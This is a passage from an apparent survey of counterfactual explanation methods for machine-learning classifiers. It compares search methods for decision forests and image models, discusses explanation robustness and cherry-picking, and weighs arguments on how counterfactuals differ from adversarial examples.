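ACE used far fewer queries than the other methods, and the number did not grow with d. But it never found the closest counterfactual, and with 21 features its counterfactuals were about 60% farther from the original input than BayCon's. They scored as more typical of the data than BayCon's, though ACE uses the same measure to discard outliers.

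Guerrero and Rojas also used ACE on a 784-pixel image, turning a handwritten 8 into a 9 with 59 queries. That is a single example, and the search started from 50 labelled points.

Simpler methods can work better for small sets of categories. One dataset consists of tic-tac-toe boards, with nine squares that can each be in three states. On one board, growing spheres used about 890,000 queries per search and succeeded in 11% of runs, although only 19,683 combinations exist. ACE found a one-square change with 60 to 70 queries, while trying every one-square change takes 18 queries.

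Chapman-Rounds and colleagues train one network to imitate the model and a second to propose small changes to the input that alter the imitation's output. Explaining a new decision then takes a single pass through the second network instead of a separate search for each person, but the proposed change may not alter the original model's output where the imitation is inaccurate.

### Decision forests

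Banks and hospitals can also use decision forests, in which many trees vote. A forest has no useful gradient because its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold. An exact search takes a lot of computation because T trees with L leaves each divide the input space into up to L^T regions, one for each combination of leaves.

Many of these combinations are empty because, for example, one leaf may require an income above £40,000 and another an income below £30,000. Even so, *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) reports more than a million non-empty regions on small datasets with only a few trees.

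The number of features also matters. Suppose a forest contains 5,000 different tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. If all the tests use the same feature, they divide its range into 5,001 intervals. If they are spread evenly over two features, they divide the input space into about 6.3 million boxes, and with ten features the number is about 10^27.

Finding the closest point in any one box is easy. Features already within the box's range stay the same, and the others move to the nearest edge. Finding the right box is hard. OCEAN, an exact method, turns the problem into an integer program (an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) and uses a solver to rule out most combinations.

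Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method, LIRE, considers only boxes that contain at least one real record. There can't be more of these than records, so the work grows in proportion to the number of records times the number of features. They compared the two methods on forests of 100 trees, with a limit of 500 seconds per search and ten inputs per dataset:

| Data | Features | Leaves per tree | LIRE, seconds | OCEAN, seconds | LIRE's ℓ2 distance ÷ the exact minimum |
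|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 52 | 0.0002 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Climate | 18 | 49 | 0.0006 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Spambase | 57 | 596 | 0.006 | 76 | 11 |
| Yeast | 8 | 734 | 0.0003 | over 500 | unknown |
| Swarm | 2,400 | 1,463 | 0.8 | over 500 | unknown |

The exact search finished on data with 57 features but not on data with eight, so the number of features is a poor guide to how long it takes. LIRE was fast on every dataset, but its counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original input as necessary on two datasets and 11 times as far on Spambase. This gap tends to widen as a forest grows, because the total number of boxes keeps rising but the number that contain records can't exceed the number of records.

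In return, LIRE's answer always shares a box with a real record. This makes it more likely to be realistic, though it can still be unrealistic because a box can be wide in features that the forest rarely tests.

Returning the nearest real record with the desired label is even faster, but on Swarm it produced changes 11 times as large as LIRE's in the ℓ2 norm and 27 times as large in the ℓ1 norm. A real record may differ from the input in nearly all 2,400 features, whereas LIRE changes only the features whose values lie outside the box.

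### Sampling the boundary

*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) collects points on the decision boundary and then returns the closest acceptable one. Its method, Segmented Sampling for Boundary Approximation (SSBA), picks random pairs of records with opposite labels and runs a binary search along the line between them to find where the label changes, to within a thousandth of the line's length. This takes about ten queries per pair regardless of the number of features, whereas a grid with ten values per feature would need 10^50 points for 50 features.

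On four datasets with 2 to 20 features, Sin and Toutounchian report ℓ2 distances 5% to 50% shorter than those of existing methods. But a point on the boundary can still be far from the input. With d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint between two random records is about √(1.5d) from a third. That is 1.7 with two features, 5.5 with 20 and 8.7 with 50, even if the nearest point on the boundary is only 1 away. These distances also vary less relative to their average as d grows, so sampling more pairs helps less.

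*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) describes a similar search in which each line starts at the input itself. If the input is near the decision boundary, the line can cross the boundary close to the input.

Searching between random pairs of records is also harder when some features must stay fixed. A point partway between a man and a woman has a value for sex that fits neither. A yes/no feature keeps the input's value only if both records share that value. If five such features are fixed, independent and evenly split, only one pair in 1,024 qualifies. When no boundary point matches the input on the fixed features, SSBA keeps all categorical features fixed and lets each numerical feature vary by up to 20%. It then returns the point closest to the boundary, which may still be on the input's side.

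### How far the counterfactual moves

Two people with similar records might expect similar explanations. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this by adding random noise to an input and measuring how far its counterfactual moved. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per feature, they proved that the average squared ℓ2 movement is exactly

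d − 1

The closest counterfactual is the point on the boundary directly opposite the input. This point does not move when the input moves towards or away from the boundary, but it moves the same distance as the input in any of the other d − 1 directions. Each of these directions adds 1 to the average.

They call this a curse of dimensionality, but the average squared length of the noise is d, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the input. The recommended change is the difference between the counterfactual and the input. It depends only on the noise perpendicular to the boundary, so its average squared movement is 1 in any dimension. Two similar applicants would therefore receive nearly the same advice from a linear model, whether it used ten features or a thousand.

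Artelt and colleagues also trained two nonlinear models, a decision tree and a classifier based on typical examples, on two overlapping Gaussian clusters generated in varying numbers of dimensions. The counterfactuals again moved further as d grew. Artelt and colleagues measured this movement in ℓ1, and the ℓ1 length of the noise also grows in proportion to d, by about 0.8 per feature.

On three standard datasets, they compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which must lie where the estimated density of the desired class is high enough. The ranges cover three kinds of model:

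| Data | Features | Average ℓ1 length of the noise | Movement of closest | Movement of plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 9.3 to 10.2 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 23.3 to 24.1 | 21.4 to 23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.7 to 57.7 | 48.8 to 49.5 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did. Plausible ones always moved less, although the difference was large only for wine. Artelt and colleagues therefore recommend plausible counterfactuals as more robust and fairer to individuals. However, the wine result counts against them when we compare the changes they recommend. If an input moves by about 10 and its counterfactual by only 2, the recommended change must shift by at least 8. Plausible counterfactuals thus give similar people more similar targets, but the changes needed to reach them may not be more similar.

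A counterfactual can also jump much further than the input moves. If an input lies halfway between two boundaries, a tiny movement can switch the closest counterfactual from one side to the other. Artelt and colleagues proved that when the input moves by at most ε, the closest counterfactual moves by at most 2ε plus twice its original distance from the input. This bound allows such jumps and doesn't depend on the input dimension d.

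Circumstances may also change after a person receives the advice. Virgolin and Fracaros distinguish setbacks in the features a person is trying to change from drift in those that should stay the same. The person can make up for a setback with more effort in the same direction, but drift can put the target permanently out of reach, for example if the feature is not allowed to move back. Advice to change two features out of 20 is easy to follow, but it depends on the other 18 staying roughly the same.

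### Choosing among near-tied answers

In the loan example, the ℓ1 answer is only 10% longer in ℓ2 than the ℓ2 answer, and the ℓ2 answer is only 20% longer in ℓ1 than the ℓ1 answer. A small change in how the bank weighs the features could reverse the order. More features create more such alternatives. Three features form three pairs, while 20 form 190, and all pairs that can supply the missing points tie in ℓ0. Distances are also nearly equal in high dimension, which adds near-ties for methods that choose among real records or points between them.

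One response is to show several counterfactuals. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced DiCE, which rewards a set of counterfactuals for differing from one another as well as for being close to the input. A provider that shows only one counterfactual, however, can choose whichever suits it.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) gives the example of a woman with a temporary job who is refused a loan. One counterfactual raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income by €1,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The first is closer to her original data in ℓ0 because it changes fewer features. The second is slightly closer in ℓ2 after rescaling, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. A bank that wants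 to hide the role of gender can look at both counterfactuals and then announce that it uses ℓ2.

They tested how easily an auditor could detect such a choice, using DiCE's random search and a random forest trained on Adult. The hypothetical provider claimed to minimise ℓ0, but ran the search with ten random seeds per person and avoided answers that changed sex, relationship or marital status. For the first ten people, every answer it gave matched the best available ℓ0. Among the first 100 people, eight answers had a worse ℓ0 than the best available.

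Randomness in the search can also hide the choice. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the run that could not alter the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted run. DiCE's random search stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so a restriction can lead it by chance to one that changes fewer features.

Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards. To make the top answer unique, the provider has to state the cost function and a tie-breaking rule, and fix the random seeds. An auditor can then check that the reported answer ranks first under the stated procedure, but can't check whether the provider tried other procedures before choosing this one.

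## When a nearby change of label explains a decision

The same search can find how much more income would have secured an applicant's loan, or a photograph nearly identical to the original that a network labels "ostrich". Wachter and colleagues called the second kind of result, an adversarial example, a counterfactual by a different name. If they are right, whether a result explains a decision must depend on something other than the search that found it.

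### One formula for loans and photographs

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter and colleagues' search with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. They assumed that the model's score is linear near the input, with weights w, and they measured change in ℓ2. If the score has to rise by m, Wachter and colleagues' search minimises

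(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

where λ is now the weight on the length. The solution is

δ = m·w/(‖w‖² + λ)

which approaches the target as λ shrinks to 0. (The published derivation loses a factor of 1/λ and so arrives at a different best value for λ.) DeepFool uses m·w/‖w‖² from the start, and Carlini and Wagner's attack moves by c·w, where c is the weight on its penalty. All three move along w, so their results can differ only in how far they go.

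For the loan applicant who was 14 points short, the formula gives the earlier ℓ2 advice to pay off £3,000 of debt, earn £2,000 more and save £1,000 more. DeepFool would return the same figures. In the 224 × 224 image example, the formula moves every value by 0.0026.

An applicant can act on the first result, but the second is a change too small to see. Part of this difference comes from the input dimension d. In a linear model with ten features, each rescaled to a typical size of 1, and weights of +1 or −1, a typical score is √10, or about 3.2. The shortest change that cancels this score moves each feature by 0.32, about a third of its typical size. The ℓ2 length of that change is 1, the same as for the image, but the image's change is spread over 150,528 values.

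Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the distance between the methods' results. The bounds grow with m and with the length of the gradient. They are looser than necessary because they allow for differences perpendicular to w, which none of the three methods produces in a linear model. No result violated a bound when the researchers tested them on three datasets: Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (10,000 defendants whom a court might release on bail), and a set of 1,000 German credit applications.

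They then ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and measured how well the rankings agreed. This test included two methods that search among the outputs of a generative model, which is a network trained to produce realistic data. C-CHVAE looks for counterfactuals and NAE for attacks. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings:

| Methods compared | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
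| Counterfactual and attack, both using gradients | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Counterfactual and attack, both using a generator | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Counterfactual and attack, one of each kind | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.86 |

A method's search procedure mattered more than whether it was designed for explanations or attacks. However, the researchers let every feature change and used ℓ2 distance throughout. This excluded fixed features and distances that favor changing few features, two of the main ways in which explanations of loan decisions usually differ from attacks. They also did not test the methods on images.

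### What the changed inputs mean

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that searching for adversarial examples and searching for counterfactual explanations are formally the same problem. They argue that the difference is in what the changed inputs mean to the person who receives the result. A change in income or grade average means something to an applicant in a way that a change in the redness of one pixel doesn't. A counterfactual that changes a job applicant's race explains the decision, even though it also gives a reason to disregard that decision.

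Browne and Swift reject two differences that Wachter and colleagues had proposed between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues argued first that attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which favour small changes to many inputs. Browne and Swift reply that the one-pixel attack makes a sparse, visible change yet explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues also argued that adversarial images don't come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reply that some of these images still fool the classifier after being printed and photographed, so an attacker can put them into the actual world.

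On this view, an explanation of an image classifier would have to refer to meaningful quantities inside the network. In Browne and Swift's hypothetical example, a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and the network would have labelled the picture "car" instead of "building" if the activation had been 0.87. They doubted in 2020 that researchers could find enough units with such clear meanings, and one known unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

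### Whether the new label is true

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that whether a change is meaningful can't define the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals, since people also attack models of tabular data and produce readable counterfactuals for images. He proposes two other criteria. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must be the closest input with a different label, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some distance ε of the original input.

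He argues for the first criterion by imagining a classifier that never makes a mistake. For a handwritten 3, the nearest input with a different label might be a real 9. That input is a counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly. The argument works only under the error-region definition of an adversarial example, not under the corrupted-instance definition.

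The argument for closeness is that unnecessary changes mislead applicants. Suppose two altered applications would both succeed, and the more distant one differs from the closer one only in the applicant's gender. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who sees only the more distant one will conclude that it mattered. A strict closeness criterion would rule out many published counterfactuals, such as those LIRE found at 11 times the minimum distance. Freiesleben treats closeness as the less essential of the two criteria.

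The two accounts agree about the "ostrich" photographs, because the changed pixels mean nothing to a viewer and the new label is false. They differ on the loan case, where Freiesleben imagines an applicant getting a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, so for Browne and Swift the change explains the decision. If she should not have received the loan, the altered form is also an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. Both descriptions seem right, because the bank's engineers can learn about a fault in the model from the form, and the applicant can use it to exploit that fault.

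The accounts also differ on handwritten digits, but in the other direction. Freiesleben describes altered images which show that a network relies on the line at the lower left to tell a 6 from a 5. No single pixel means anything on its own, but a person can understand the change as a whole. Browne and Swift's criterion is therefore more convincing when applied to the visible change than to each input feature separately.

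Freiesleben's first criterion needs a true label, which may be expensive to obtain, and some inputs don't have one. The criterion also doesn't measure whether a result is faithful to the model. He cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who showed that adversarial examples can arise from patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. Such an adversarial example may correctly show what would have reversed the decision, but it fails as an explanation because nobody can tell what the pattern is.

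People supply the true labels for images, and small changes to an image can sway people too. Freiesleben cites a 2018 study of this effect by Elsayed and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. As the title indicates, the people in the study had limited time to look. Whether such an image counts as misclassified may therefore depend on how long the people who label it can look.

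### Why the nearest point is often unlike the data

Freiesleben points out that photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that training images from different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to lie in a region the training data did not cover, where the classifier is less reliable. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with spheres, the nearest error was likewise much closer to a typical point than other data points were.

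Most directions in pixel space also lead away from the data. If photographs could vary in 100 independent directions around a given 224 × 224 colour image, the component of a random direction along them would be only about 2.6% of its length. In a table with ten features that vary in five independent directions, it would be about 71%. The classifier's gradient isn't a random direction, but nothing keeps a search in pixel space near the data unless that gradient happens to point along the directions in which photographs vary.

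Freiesleben gives three reasons why the same search works better on tabular data. Models with few features tend to extrapolate better, partly because their designers can build in background knowledge. The features also depend on one another in simpler ways, and sparse changes often leave those dependencies intact. Finally, researchers add constraints to keep the result realistic. The search can still produce unrealistic results, such as the counterfactuals that added a degree without raising the person's age. A person who receives that advice can see the problem, but nobody can inspect 150,528 pixel changes and notice that their combination never occurs in photographs.

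A better distance might not solve the problem for images. Freiesleben notes that an adversarial image can look almost identical to the original. The two would be very close under any distance that matched human perception, so the search would still find the adversarial image. He leaves the question open, but suspects that such images also exist because networks haven't learned the robust concepts that people use.

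### Searching with fewer dimensions

Giving the search fewer directions is one way to keep it nearer to the data. In *Less is More*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023) modified label-only attacks to choose search directions on a coarse grid, then enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image with a standard formula. They measured the results with two scores, for which lower means closer to the originals. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of a set of altered images with those of the originals, using another network's internal features. LPIPS compares each altered image with its own original and correlates with human judgements of similarity.

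The table shows HopSkipJump on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 and 40,000 queries:

| Network | Search grid | FID | LPIPS | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 32 × 32 (full) | 0.244 | 0.68 | 27.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 16 × 16 | 0.074 | 0.65 | 29.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 4 × 4 | 0.026 | 0.71 | 13.0% |
| Ordinary | 32 × 32 (full) | 0.240 | 0.50 | 100% |
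| Ordinary | 16 × 16 | 0.085 | 0.54 | 98.4% |
| Ordinary | 4 × 4 | 0.012 | 0.65 | 47.2% |

Garcia and colleagues summarise this by saying that the samples are up to ten times nearer the data manifold. On the ordinary network, FID fell even more, by a factor of 20. But FID is a proxy for that distance, and it may have fallen because smooth changes disturb the features FID takes from another network less. LPIPS did not fall along with FID, and on the ordinary network it rose.

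The pattern has exceptions. On ImageNet, a 16 × 16 grid cut FID to about a fifth, but a 64 × 64 grid raised it from 1.99 to 2.87 on the ordinary network. With a second attack, Sign-OPT, a 4 × 4 grid raised FID on CIFAR-10 from 0.023 to 0.252.

The theoretical argument rests on a calculation by Garcia and colleagues of how much information a model's gradient carries about Gaussian data. As the dimension d grows, the total information rises but the average per dimension falls. This gives some reason to expect a better search direction in fewer dimensions, but no reason specific to photographs.

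Adversarial images don't become explanations just because they lie closer to the data. Garcia and colleagues describe adversarial examples near the manifold as generalisation errors, meaning realistic inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Searching among a generator's images

Most methods for image counterfactuals rely on a generator to keep the result realistic. The generator g turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image g(z). *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the basic version. An encoder finds the z that best reproduces the original image, and the search then repeats the step

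z ← z + η∇f(g(z))

until the classifier's score f reaches the target. Here η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to z. Any part of the classifier's gradient that points in a direction the generator can't produce drops out of the calculation.

The result is then a nearby input with another label among those that this generator can make, rather than the nearest of all such inputs. The search also starts from a reconstruction instead of the original image. Shamir and colleagues' reconstructions were further from their originals than the nearest adversarial examples were, so a classifier could give the reconstruction a different label before the search begins.

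*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) gives a theorem that supports latent search. For a smooth, invertible generator and a suitable measure of distance between latent vectors, a gradient step in z has the same result as a step along the data manifold, up to an error proportional to the square of the step size. The theorem assumes that the generator's outputs are the data manifold, so it can't establish that those outputs are realistic.

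*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that ordinary gradient steps can carry the latent vector z away from the region the generator was trained on, which forces the generator to extrapolate. The paper proposes measuring distance so that paths become longer where the generator is uncertain. This discourages the search from leaving the training region but does not prevent it.

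Staying on the manifold isn't enough either. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, cite several studies that found realistic adversarial examples. They agree with Browne and Swift that being a possible image doesn't make a result an explanation, but they argue that a better distance can. Theirs adds up how much the internal features of a robust network change along a path of generated images. The search has two stages:

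1. Start with a path from the original image to a real example of the target class, and adjust the points in between to make the path as short as possible in this distance.
2. Release the far end and pull it towards the original while keeping the target label. At intervals, cut the path back to the closest point that already has that label.

Zaher and colleagues report that this method outperformed earlier latent searches on three image datasets. Freiesleben's objection to perceptual distances still seems to apply, because a change that hardly affects the robust features counts as small under this distance even if it fools the classifier. Starting from a real example and allowing only generated images may therefore be much of what prevents such changes. The explanation also depends on three networks: the classifier, the generator and the robust network used to measure distance.

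### Diffusion models and stand-in classifiers

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, so a classifier can influence the result at many points. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two main designs. ACE passes the classifier's gradient through the noising and denoising process at every iteration, which filters out adversarial directions. DiME and FastDiME instead encode the original image once, then use the classifier to guide changes to the encoded version.

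*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) applies such guidance inside a large pretrained model that works on compressed images. In one family of these models, the state at time t is (1 − t)z₀ + tε, where z₀ is the compressed image and ε is noise, so the two have equal weight at t = 1/2.

Most classifiers learn from clean images, but *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) points out that existing diffusion methods need a classifier that works reliably on noisy images. If a hospital's classifier is unreliable on them, its developers may have to train another, and the counterfactual would then partly explain the new classifier instead of the one the hospital uses.

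Oueslati and colleagues avoid this by building the classifier into the generator, through a layer whose units stand for concepts that people understand. A user can switch a concept on or off and see a new image in which little else has changed. Such an image comes close to the hubcap explanation that Browne and Swift imagined. But the method explains the built-in classifier, so it is of limited use for understanding a different one already in use.

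A simpler stand-in makes the same difficulty easy to see. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) trains a linear imitation of the classifier on a large model's latent vectors. If the imitation's score is w·z, moving z along a chosen component v by

−2(w·z)/(w·v)

exactly reverses the score. With a score of 3 and w·v equal to 0.5, the move is −12, which takes the score to −3. No search is necessary. But the calculation goes twice as far as the imitation's boundary, so it isn't the smallest change, and it guarantees nothing about the original classifier where the two disagree. Freiesleben considers stand-ins more of a problem for explanations than for attacks, because an attack only has to work.

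### Robust classifiers

Another remedy is to change the classifier. According to Zaher and colleagues, several studies have found that the gradients of robust networks align with human perception, and that ordinary searches on such networks can produce meaningful counterfactuals. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that recognisable animals appeared only when they searched the most robust networks. An invisible change can't reverse a robust network's classification, so the search has to make a larger change, which is more likely to resemble the new class.

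The meaning of the result depends on which classifier makes the decisions. If the robust network makes them, no generator is needed, and we can still claim that this change, and probably none much smaller, would have reversed the decision. However, robust networks are usually somewhat less accurate on unmodified images. If an ordinary network makes the decisions, a counterfactual for a robust network trained on the same images may look convincing but be irrelevant, because the two networks can give a photograph the same label for different reasons.

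### Changing only part of the picture

Sparse visual counterfactuals limit the change to a region or a recognisable feature, rather than to a small number of pixels.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work by Goyal and colleagues that needs no generator. They copied regions from a "distractor" image into the image they wanted to explain. Every part of the result comes from a real image, though the combination may never occur. This allows a more specific claim, that the classifier's output would have changed if a given part of the image had looked like a given part of the distractor.

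ACE and FastDiME combine a generator with an ℓ1 penalty and a procedure called RePaint, which restores the original pixels in parts of the image. Bender and colleagues apply RePaint at every step of their search. They argue that applying it only at the end, as ACE does, can make the change sparser but worse in other ways.

They also argue that a sparse change can be better than the smallest one. Suppose a face is on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint pattern across unrelated pixels would be enough to change the label, but a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand. The clearer change doesn't meet Freiesleben's requirement of closeness, so the changed image no longer shows how close the original was to getting the other label.

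### The classifier or the generator

A generator can make a counterfactual misleading. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* warns that a generated image may reflect the generator's biases, which are hard to separate from the classifier's boundary or from artefacts of the search.

Suppose a classifier decides whether a person is blond from hair colour alone, and that people with darker hair tend to have beards in the generator's training photographs. If the generator can only change the two together, a search that darkens the hair also adds a beard. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the classifier responds to beards. Removing the beard and running the classifier again tests this. If the label stays the same, the beard appeared because of the generator, not the classifier.

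The opposite error is harder to detect. A classifier may rely on something the generator can't reproduce, such as a faint mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A search in pixel space could find the mark, but a search among generated images would have to change something else to reach the new label. The resulting image would look more realistic but explain less of the classifier's decision, because it wouldn't reveal the role of the mark. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) notes that counterfactuals can fail to match the model's decision logic, and cites work that prioritizes faithfulness over plausibility.

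Bender and colleagues take a similar position. Image editing aims for a good picture, whereas an explanation must show what the classifier uses. They would rather have a poor image that shows the classifier relying on the background than a beautiful one that hides this.

### Three criteria from 2025

Bender and colleagues adapted three criteria for visual counterfactuals from a 1993 paper by Swartout and Moore on expert systems:

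- fidelity: the change is plausible in practice, and the classifier responds to it strongly, not through a quirk at one point;
- understandability: only a few features change, and a person can interpret them;
- sufficiency: the explanation includes several different counterfactuals if several factors affect the decision.

According to the paper that introduces Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), DiME, ACE and FastDiME all use a generator to keep changes plausible, but none guards against realistic adversarial examples or actively looks for varied counterfactuals. SCE trains a smoother imitation of the classifier and follows the imitation's gradient, stopping only when the original classifier changes its prediction. To find a second counterfactual, it blocks the directions it used for the first.

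The smoothing changes what "fidelity" means. Wachter and colleagues wanted to know what would have reversed one decision, so if a quirk of the classifier would have done so, the quirk is the correct answer. Bender and colleagues want to show how the classifier behaves more generally, so they treat the quirk as noise. An engineer looking for faults may prefer Bender's approach, but a person whose scan was misclassified because of the quirk has reason to prefer Wachter's.

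Bender and colleagues also used SCE's counterfactuals to make a classifier rely less on misleading correlations, and report that its overall accuracy improved. This is better evidence that the counterfactuals had identified something the classifier used than a realistic picture would be, because a change that came only from the generator would be unlikely to help improve the classifier.
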